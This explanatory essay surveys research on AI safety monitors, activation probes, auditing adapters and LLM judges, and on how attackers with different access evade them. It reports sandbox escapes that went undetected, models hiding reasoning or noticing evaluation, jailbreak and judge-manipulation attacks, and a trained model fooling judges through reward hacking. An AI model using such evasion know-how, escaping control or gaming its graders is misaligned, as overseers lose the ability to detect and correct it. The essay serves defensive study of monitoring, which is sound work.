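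*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a successful attack on another detector that relied on information the attacker was not supposed to know. Such a secret helps only if the monitor's decision depends on it in the cases an attacker would try.

### What the watermark costs

Activation watermarking changes the model that customers use, so it can make the model worse at other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 84.2% to 77.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 22.4% to 19.8% on a harder mathematics test. Scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points, and two of them rose slightly. Aremu and colleagues suggest that mathematics scores fell most because a small disturbance can spoil a calculation with many steps. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scored only half a point lower on a test of following instructions,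 but they don't give its mathematics scores.

In return, the monitor adds almost no computation to each response, because the similarity test is a short calculation on numbers the model has already produced. A guard model has to read every response separately, so the saving is large for a provider with millions of users. However, a homework service for children might not accept a seven-point drop in its mathematics score.

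The method performed much better on a narrower task. Aremu and colleagues taught a model invented personal details about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate secret direction. The monitor then caught about 80% of attempts to extract a person's details, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It also identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It is much clearer whether a response reveals a particular password than whether it is harmful, and the training examples could cover the narrower task almost completely, so a secret key may be most useful for protecting a short list of specific facts.

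### If the attacker could see verdicts

Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed monitor. Their results therefore apply to a provider who reviews flags silently, but not to one who withholds flagged responses.

There is some reason to expect the key to become less effective as customers see more verdicts, as the hidden signs of a data-stream sketch do when an attacker sees its estimates. Like the sketch, the similarity score multiplies an input by a secret list of random numbers and adds up the results. The theorems about sketches don't transfer directly, because a customer chooses words, controls the activations only indirectly, and would see yes-or-no verdicts instead of numerical estimates. Still, a key that survives unlimited queries to the model might not survive even a few thousand verdicts.

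Testers can be given this access, and *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a red-teaming exercise that did so for a different monitor. Next to each response, a dashboard showed whether the monitor had detected the request or would block it, along with harmfulness scores. The testers could also clear the monitor's memory and start again. Repeating this exercise on a keyed monitor, with a different limit on the number of verdicts each time, would give providers an idea of how often to change the key.

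### Three levels of knowledge about a guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry experiment that varies what the attacker knows but not whether the attacker has adapted. The paper describes a monitor that Uber runs in front of customer-facing AI agents. Each agent has a list of permitted intents, such as booking a hotel or changing a flight. A language model reads the customer's message and this list, then answers "allow" or "block". It checks the agent's reply in the same way.

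On a benchmark of 2,000 messages, the best version of this guardrail blocked 97.0% of malicious messages and 93.5% of harmless requests that had nothing to do with the agent's job. It wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. The messages were fixed in advance, so these rates are for an attacker who doesn't adapt.

In additional tests, Pal and colleagues had several language models attack the guardrail, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave the attackers three levels of knowledge:

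- the general architecture of the system
- the exact model behind the guardrail and the structure of its prompt
- the list of permitted intents, word for word

An attacker whose first attempt failed could try again over several turns, and so received at least some feedback. Once the attacker knew there was a guardrail, knowing the exact model didn't help further. Having the list helped most. In the worst case, where the most capable attacker had the list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks. It blocked at least 90% in all other cases.

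The finding about the exact model is plausible, because an attacker who knows only the model's name has to guess the rest of the prompt, including the list, before a private copy behaves like the real guardrail. But Pal and colleagues don't give separate rates for the three levels or the number of attacks at each, so a reader can't tell whether knowing the model really made no difference or the test was too small to detect a difference.

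A bigger problem is that the attackers often refused to attack. They refused on the first turn 17% to 71% of the time, because their developers had trained them not to write malicious prompts. Suppose a model refuses half the time and the 85% counts each refusal as a blocked attack. Out of 100 attempts, 50 were refusals and 15 got through, so the guardrail stopped only 35 of the 50 real attacks, or 70%. With a refusal rate of 71%, it would have stopped 14 of 29, which is less than half. If the 85% excludes refusals, it doesn't need this correction, but the remaining attacks may be the milder ones that the models were willing to write. Either way, the test is weak evidence of how well a person or a model without safety training would do, since neither would have this handicap.

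Pal and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real attacker would obtain the exact list. An attacker may not get the exact wording, but the list describes what the agent does for customers, and anyone can learn much of that by using the agent for an afternoon. Uber also can't replace a leaked list the way it could replace a leaked key, because the new list would have to permit the same services. It is therefore safer to treat the list as public and to use the worst case, despite its weaknesses, as the estimate for a determined attacker.

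### When the model is the attacker

Experimenters can also vary the information a monitored model has. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that monitors were substantially worse at detecting covert misbehaviour by AI agents when the agents had information about the monitoring. Giving the monitor more information helped less than the researchers had expected.

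Evaluators face a similar problem with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an audit that uses only a small model's answers. Its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560, where 0.5 is chance, once the attacker adapted to the audit.

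## Experiments on monitors that read activations or inspect weights

The sandbagging audit whose performance fell almost to chance used only the model's answers. A developer with the weights can also examine the model's internals, where deception may be harder to hide than in text. How much this helps still depends on the attacker, and the usual terms make the attacker easy to overlook.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

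A "white-box monitor" reads a model's activations or weights. The term describes what the defender can see, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box auditor, whereas in a "white-box attack" the attacker sees the internals. Either can occur without the other. If a company monitors the activations of a model it keeps on its own servers, the monitor is white-box but the company's customers see only text. If the company instead puts a text classifier in front of a model that anyone can download, an attacker can read every activation even though the monitor reads only text.

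Researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe either the attacker's access or the defender's, sometimes in the same paper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak technique "white box" because the attacker uses the model's gradients, and they call text classifiers "black-box" because the defender doesn't use the model's internals. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare "white-box" auditing tools, which let the auditor see the model's internals. The phrase "robust white-box monitor" therefore doesn't specify what the attacker can see, so the claim still needs an access profile.

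### How a linear probe scores a prompt

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes an activation, a list of numbers, for every token. A linear probe computes a single score from one layer's activations.

1. For each token, the probe multiplies the activation, entry by entry, by a fixed list of weights w and adds up the results.
2. It averages these sums over all the tokens.
3. It adds a constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
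4. If this number is above the threshold, the probe flags the prompt.

For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score is

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Suppose that w = (2, −1), b = −1 and each activation has only two entries. A prompt with the activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1) gives the weighted sums 2, 5 and −1, which average 2. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the prompt.

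Training chooses w and b so that prompts labelled harmful score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Activation watermarking also compares activations with a list of numbers, but the provider draws that list at random and changes the model to fit it, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Both methods take equally little compute to run.

The averaging in step 2 makes harmful requests hard to detect in long prompts. If 20 harmful tokens have a sum of 10 each and all other tokens have −1, the average is 1.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. A probe can avoid this by averaging over short windows and keeping only the highest result. However, a longer harmless prompt then has more windows that could score high by chance, so false alarms become more likely.

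### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. These requests are hard for a monitor to identify because a student asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as someone planning a break-in. The researchers compared the probes with text classifiers, which were Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt as an attack or not.

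The researchers chose the probes' thresholds using one set of prompts and tested the probes on deliberately different ones. Some test prompts contained around 900,000 tokens of code, and others were conversations that started innocently and became malicious after several turns. When choosing a threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since real attacks are rare.

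The table compares a linear probe, the window-based probe that the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
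| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Public jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguises written by a model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected when scores are averaged over many tokens. The selected probe fixed this without training on long prompts. Training an older kind of probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. Other designs flagged too many harmless prompts. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

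Overall, the probes came close to the best text classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, a variant of their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't support their statement at one point that the variant outperforms all the language models. The figures are also highly uncertain, so "comparable" is a fairer description.

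The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a slightly lower error than either monitor alone, though again with wide error bars. Flash never sees a prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless, so it can't correct the probe's worst mistakes. An attacker who adapts could exploit this weakness, which an average error rate doesn't show.

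The last two rows of the table are the adversarial tests, and they assume the attacker has little access. For the first, the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to their short attacks without tailoring them to the probe. For the second, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise each attack as a story and used an automated grader to check that the response to it was still harmful. They call this "adaptive red teaming", but the attacker model wrote each disguise in a single attempt. In an earlier version, the attacker model revised its attempts using feedback, but this didn't work significantly better. The researchers did use AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to improve the attacker model's instructions, so they designed the attack using feedback, although the attacker model received none on individual prompts.

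The new design cut the share of missed public jailbreaks from 70% to 2%, but the share of missed disguises only from 48% to 42%. A test with public jailbreaks alone would have suggested that the selected probe had nearly solved the problem. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they recommend combining probes with other defences, such as action against individual users.

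Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini. Gemini's customers can't read its activations, but any customer who can tell when the monitor blocks a prompt has query access to the monitor. Neither adversarial test gave an attacker a fixed number of queries to the finished probe, so the table doesn't show how long the probe would withstand attacks from such a customer.

### A non-adaptive attacker, stated in advance

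In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also test monitors against attackers who don't adapt, but they explicitly exclude adaptive attacks from the study's scope. They ask whether detectors have serious gaps even before anyone adapts to them. Their attacker submits published jailbreak prompts, has no access to the detector and doesn't optimise anything against it. The defender has to keep the false alarm rate within a fixed limit of 5% or 1%.

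The researchers tested four detectors that use a model's internals, including a linear probe, on four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used twelve families of jailbreaks. For comparison, they added a text-only filter that looks for improbable strings of words.

They first found that a monitor's false alarm and detection rates depend on which harmless prompts are used to set its threshold. When they set thresholds to flag 5% of curated instructions, the linear probe flagged between 12% and 20% of real users' prompts, depending on the model, and a detector called MTK flagged between 12% and 27%. Using real users' prompts to set the thresholds brought false alarms back to about 5% but also reduced detection. On the Vicuna model, the linear probe's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 77% to 40%. A claim about a monitor should therefore also state the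 source of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold.

With a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average. The linear probe was the best of them on three of the four models:

| Model | Linear probe's AUC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 51% | 29% |
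| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40% | 19% |

The AUC does not show these gaps. On Llama-3, MTK had the highest average AUC in the study, 0.962, but it caught only 17% of jailbreaks at the 1% budget. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate for a single family. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and all of that family when it flagged 7.6%, a difference of eleven false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts in the test.

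A detector's coverage also depends on its reference examples. MTK compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 harmless and harmful examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts that resembled the family it kept missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection overall, and the average for the other eleven fell from 47% to 10%. The researchers made this change as defenders studying the detector, but it suggests that an access profile for such a monitor should cover the reference examples as well as the weights, because anyone who can alter an eighth of the examples can alter what the monitor catches.

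The study's main claim is sound despite its weak attacker because it concerns detector failures, which an attacker with more access could also cause by copying a published jailbreak. An attacker who knows which jailbreak families a detector misses can exceed the average success rate by using only those families.

Its successes carry over much less well. On three of the four models, the text filter caught every prompt in the family that MTK found so hard on Llama-2, even at the 1% budget. Across all twelve families, though, it caught at most 17% on average, so an attacker who knew about the filter would choose a different family. If a company advertised the filter as robust based on the first result, its claim would apply only to attackers who don't know which filter they face.

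The detection rates also count attack prompts, whether or not the model answered them harmfully. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard, which required harm that somebody could act on. The average evasion rate of 58% or more at the 1% budget therefore measures how often attack prompts get past the detectors, and the share of attempts that do any damage could be far lower.

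### Attackers who know about the probe

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested a probe that reads activations at the start of the model's response instead of during the prompt. Mitra reported that, on a Llama model, the probe caught 80% of ordinary attempts and 65% of attempts designed with the probe in mind. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so these rates are not evidence of how well the probe works or whether knowing about it helps an attacker.

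Mitra's note exempts a theoretical argument about defences that check at a single layer whether an activation resembles harmless ones. The argument is that such a defence can't stop an attack whose activations resemble harmless ones at that layer, which is true almost by definition. The operator of a closed model needs to know how hard it is for an attacker who controls only the text of a prompt to produce such activations, and the argument doesn't establish this.

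Better evidence comes from the ordinary probe that Aremu and colleagues used for comparison, because attackers evaded it more often after practising on a surrogate. Tehabsim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which attackers who knew about monitors of internal states evaded them. The effect also appears in monitors that read an agent's transcript. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that one such monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of standard sabotage attempts and up to 23% of better-prepared ones.

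### Introspection Adapters

An audit can also work on a model's weights before anyone uses the model. Shenoy and colleagues developed a tool meant to make a model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. It is for models that share a common base, such as the versions of Llama that companies have fine-tuned for their own purposes.

1. The auditor takes the base model and fine-tunes hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy might play down fire risks, and another might make mistakes only when someone asks it to correct spelling.
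2. The auditor trains an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits any of the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy should describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. A second round of training teaches the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. The auditor attaches the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and asks whether it has any unusual habits.

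The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as covert loyalty to a government, and to deny them when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that let it examine the model's internals.

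Another test imitated an attack on a fine-tuning service, where a customer supplies training data and the provider does the training. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that behaved normally in plain language but complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. Much of the training data was encrypted and the rest looked harmless, so inspecting the data might not have revealed the attack. The audit produced five guesses per model and ran five times on each. It found the problem in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%), and at least once for seven of the nine models.

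These success rates are difficult to compare with a monitor's, because every model in the two tests had something to find. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to attribute behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. In a test on two models that deliberately did badly on evaluations (sandbagging), 33.0% of the adapter's responses reported sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar models with other hidden behaviours. One such response therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, raising an auditor's estimate from 1%, for example, to about 2%. That may justify further investigation, but it isn't enough to reject a customer's model.

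Shenoy and colleagues assumed a fine-tuning service, so their attacker supplies data but has no direct access to the weights. A second team found the audit unreliable against an attacker who controls the weights that a supplier releases. The two results are compatible. A provider that trains customers' models on its own machines can use the adapter as one check among several, but an insurance company that buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust shouldn't rely on it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, a supplier who controls training also has a strong advantage, although the theorems cover much simpler models.

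The second team concluded that anyone who publishes an auditing method should answer three questions about the attacker:

- When can the attacker act? An audit may be sound until somebody changes the weights between the auditor's preparation and the model's release.
- What can the attacker touch? The answer might be the training data or the released weights. It also matters which model or measurement the auditor treats as a trustworthy reference.
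- What does the attacker know, and can they adapt to the audit?

These questions correspond to the timing, changes and reading in an access profile. The third is open even for the attacker Shenoy and colleagues had in mind. The AuditBench models were trained to resist questioning, and the models in the fine-tuning test hid their behaviour behind a cipher, but neither group was built to evade an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so if a provider used one unchanged, a customer could run the same audit in private before submitting any data.

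An access profile would also include the number of attempts the attacker gets. Suppose that the audit catches each submission independently with a probability of 57.8%, and that the provider only rejects the data it catches. A customer with three attempts would get at least one model through 81% of the time.

### The access profile of a monitored model

The attackers in these experiments are people, or models standing in for people, but a monitored model could also evade oversight on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell what an AI system is doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends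 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. An unnamed newer model did so in 32%, and earlier models in less than 15%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

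The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure is a better guide to what this version of the model did when told to escape, and the 45% figure to what it could do if it stopped refusing. Neither figure describes the product that customers use, because the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

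The 45% figure counts only attempts that both succeeded and went unnoticed, so it is not an evasion rate in the usual sense. Suppose one model escapes in 60% of its attempts and another in 20%, and the monitor misses three quarters of both models' escapes. The rates of undetected escape would be 45% and 15%, even though the monitor did equally well against both. A rise in this rate could mean that models hide their actions better, that they are better at escaping, or both. The combined rate is what matters to an operator, but anyone who wants to improve the monitor needs to know the escape rate and the share of escapes it misses separately.

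Monitors that read a model's written reasoning face a different problem because models need to write less of it. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that the institute estimates would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested such omissions only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they happen in ordinary use.

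OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both abilities to ordinary model development. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model can therefore become a stronger attacker without any change in its access, so a claim about a monitor should name the model as well as the access profile.

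The model's access is unusual because it produces the reasoning and actions that the monitor reads, whereas a user has to guess how the model will respond. The model also computes the activations that a probe reads, but it doesn't have activation access in the ordinary sense because it doesn't receive them as a list of numbers that it can inspect and edit. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can change them on purpose, though training against a probe's score can certainly change them.

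What the model knows is also hard to control. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. A model may be aware of a monitor even if the experimenter doesn't mention it. Kale and colleagues found that informed agents are harder to catch, which suggests testing the same model with and without a description of the monitor and checking what it appears to believe in each case.

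How much feedback a model gets and how many attempts it can make depend on how the operator uses it. A model normally retains nothing from one run to the next, but an agent that keeps notes could record which actions were blocked. If thousands of copies share such notes, their attempts count toward a single query budget, even if each copy made only a few.

Tests with human attackers don't cover most of this profile. The Gemini probes, for example, read only the prompt. If a user asks an agent to clean up a database and the agent decides on its own to disable logging, the prompt is harmless and the probe should not flag it.

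## Experiments on language models used as judges

People who try to evade a monitor are usually breaking a service's rules, while those who attack a judge more often have legitimate access to it. Such an attacker might be a company that enters a leaderboard or a model in training. It may submit thousands or even millions of outputs and get a score for each one, which is far more feedback than an attacker gets from a monitor that flags silently.

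### A formal definition of a judge

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function that a language model computes:

R = P_θ(X, C)

- X is the set of samples that the judge evaluates, such as one essay or two competing summaries.
- C is the evaluation context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and any examples of judged answers.
- θ stands for the model's parameters.
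- R is the output, such as a score, a preference, a ranking or a written explanation.

If X contains one sample, the judge gives it an absolute score (pointwise evaluation). If X contains two, the judge picks the better one (pairwise evaluation). With more than two, it ranks them.

The attacker normally controls only one of the samples being judged. In pointwise evaluation, any undeserved point is a gain. In pairwise evaluation, the sample has to beat a rival that the attacker usually can't see, so raising its score from 4 to 7 doesn't help if the rival deserves an 8. Some judges also favour the answer in a particular position, so evaluators often run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

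### What attackers gain and what they can see

An undeserved score on a leaderboard raises a model's rank. In a safety test, where the judge decides whether a model's answers are harmful, the model's developer benefits if the judge misses harmful ones. If the judge instead marks harmless answers as harmful, a new attack looks more successful, which benefits someone who wants to show that it works. In training, an undeserved score gives the model a higher reward.

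The formal definition makes it easy to list an attacker's access, since each symbol is something they may or may not see. These are typical cases:

| Attacker | Context C | Parameters θ | Output R | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leaderboard entrant | Often public | Hidden | None before the entry counts | One |
| Repeat entrant | Often public | Hidden | A score or rank per entry | Limited by the rules |
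| Anyone, if the judge has open weights | Often public | Full copy | Everything, in private | Unlimited in private |
| Model in training | Usually not shown | Not shown | A score for every attempt | Thousands to millions |

A rule of one entry per team does little to limit practice against the judge if the leaderboard uses an open-weight judge and publishes its prompt, because entrants can practise on their own copy. Evaluators can deliberately withhold feedback. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of how well models keep refusing over several turns, the attacking model sees the other model's replies but never the judges' scores, so it has input-only access to the judges.

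### RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustJudge, an automated framework for attacking judges. The first version covered 15 attack methods, 7 defences and 12 judge models. The figures below come from a later revision, which has 8 defences and 13 models.

The researchers had a small model write deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarising and mathematics, and checked by hand that the answers were poor. Each attack altered a poor answer and submitted it. In pairwise tests, the judge had to choose between this answer and a good reference answer, in both orders. In pointwise tests, the researchers compared the scores before and after the alteration. Since an alteration might really improve an answer, they subtracted any change in measured quality:

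manipulation = (change in score) / 10 − change in quality

If the score rises from 3 to 6 while the quality falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the manipulation is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. An attack counts as successful if the manipulation is above zero.

The strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time in pointwise tests on translation and 51.06% of the time in pairwise tests. The pointwise figure sounds worse than it is because an attack counts as successful even if the score stays the same and the measured quality drops by 0.01. With GPT-5 as the judge, seven attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, but the average manipulation was only 0.12, or a little over one point on a ten-point scale. The pairwise figure is closer to what a leaderboard entrant cares about, but it also needs a baseline, because a judge that always picked the first answer would fail half the time without any attack.

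The 15 methods assumed quite different access:

- Eight made a fixed change to the answer and used no feedback from the judge, though the attacker knew the task and whether the judge was scoring or comparing.
- Three searched for a better-scoring answer with the help of a judge's responses.
- One used a judge's output probabilities.
- Two used the weights of a model, often a surrogate, and one used the probabilities of a separate attack model.

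The strongest attack was one of the eight that needed no feedback, so the operator of a leaderboard could not have stopped it by hiding the scores. Attacks that used weights did poorly, partly because what worked on one model often failed on another and partly because the researchers limited the computing time for these attacks. As with the image classifiers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared, this doesn't mean that seeing the weights is a handicap.

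Attack success also depended on the task. In pairwise tests, attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time on text summaries but only about 30% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. In mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% to 60.0% depending on the judge.

### The prompt template

The evaluation context can matter as much as the model. Al Masoud and colleagues cite figures from RobustJudge's first version, in which changing only the prompt template shifted attack success by up to 40 percentage points. The revision contains larger shifts. The table gives pairwise success rates for one attack on translation with three widely used templates and a fourth that the researchers designed to be more robust.

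| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | New template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Arena-Hard is the best of the four templates for Llama and by far the worst for Mistral, so calling a template robust means little without naming the model. The new template from Li, Xu and colleagues outperformed the existing ones for Qwen and Mistral, but OpenChat, the model they used to design it, did worse with it than with any of the others. This contradicts their claim that the new template consistently outperforms the existing ones.

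The defences that reduced successful attacks also made the judge less useful on harmless submissions. Without a defence, attacks on translation succeeded about 60% of the time. Splitting the submitted text into different tokens cut this to 16.8%, but left the judge's scores for ordinary answers only about 30% as useful. Screening submissions with another language model cut it to 27.3%, but rejected a third of the harmless ones. Three defences that only changed the prompt's wording or layout didn't reduce the rate. None of the attackers knew which defence they faced, so these results apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

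The researchers also tested attacks on a commercial judge, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, as a customer who sees the scores but not the prompt or the model. Fixed attacks barely changed the scores, and a search guided by the scores didn't reliably raise them either. But after further changes, the overall score of one flawed answer varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, although its errors remained. This single example doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

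### Newer judges and three levels of knowledge

Later tests include stronger models, though *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) still used older judges. It reports attack success rates of 73.8% against a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 72.3% against one with 27 billion, so the larger model was hardly safer. The rates against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were between 25.3% and 45.7%.

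Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested current models and specified the attacker's knowledge more carefully, at three levels. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the judge's decision. At the middle level, which the researchers consider realistic, the attacker also knows the published question template. At the highest level, the attacker buys access to the judge and practises on it. The judges in this study act as monitors because they decide whether to let a message through. They include GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for questions set in advance.

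The researchers also sent each judge the same input again without any attack. The general-purpose language models changed their decision in 4.0% to 8.6% of cases, so an attack that appears to succeed 5% of the time against one of them may have no effect.

After one fixed alteration, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the harmful requests it had previously blocked, while Jev let through only 9%. The alteration also made the requests milder, so some of them may have been correctly let through. Jev was stricter with harmless requests too, flagging 27% of them, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models. Its advantage disappeared on phishing emails. After the most effective alteration, Jev let through 29% of the emails it had previously flagged, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% for three GLM models.

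Attackers at the highest level of knowledge ran an automated search against the moderation judges. It succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra and on 5 of 50 against Jev, a difference that could be due to chance. The 22% success rate against GPT-6 Astra underestimates what such an attacker could achieve, because they could also send the fixed alteration that succeeded 56% of the time. Because the researchers used different attacks at different levels, their results don't show how much each level of knowledge adds.

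### Training as query access

A model that a developer trains on a judge's scores has query access to that judge, whether or not anybody regards the model as an attacker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a common procedure:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 9.
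3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose that six answers score 5, one scores 4 and one scores 6. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the best answer is two standard deviations above the average and gets +2. If the two outliers had scored 4.9 and 5.1, the best answer would still get +2. Training can reward a tiny advantage if the score is fine-grained enough to show it. Liu and colleagues made the score very fine-grained by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that gives 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 returns 7.4, which shows how close it came to the higher score.

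Their runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. The longest runs therefore included about 1.2 million scored attempts if the batch size counts answers, or 9.8 million if it counts prompts with eight answers each. The training program uses low scores to teach the model what to avoid. Nobody bans the model for a bad attempt, so the earlier calculation, in which a ban after the first flag held an attacker to a 20% chance of success, does not apply here.

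*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that graded ratings train a model more effectively than true-or-false verdicts, even though judges that gave ratings weren't consistently more accurate. Finer feedback presumably also makes a judge's weak spots easier to find, though the experiment didn't test this.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on the scores of a judge that had learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The trained model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. When the researchers read 100 of its answers, they found the same deceptive pattern throughout, in place of the writing that users had asked for. The model fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, although it had received no scores from either in training.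 The small judge used in training had in effect served as a surrogate for them. Models trained on judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning didn't fool gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that the quality of the surrogate mattered.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

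score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise a judge's score by improving the answers or by exploiting the judge's bias, for example by making answers longer if the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Researchers call exploiting the bias reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that optimisation favours answers whose scores don't match how well they do the task, because the score is easiest to raise there.

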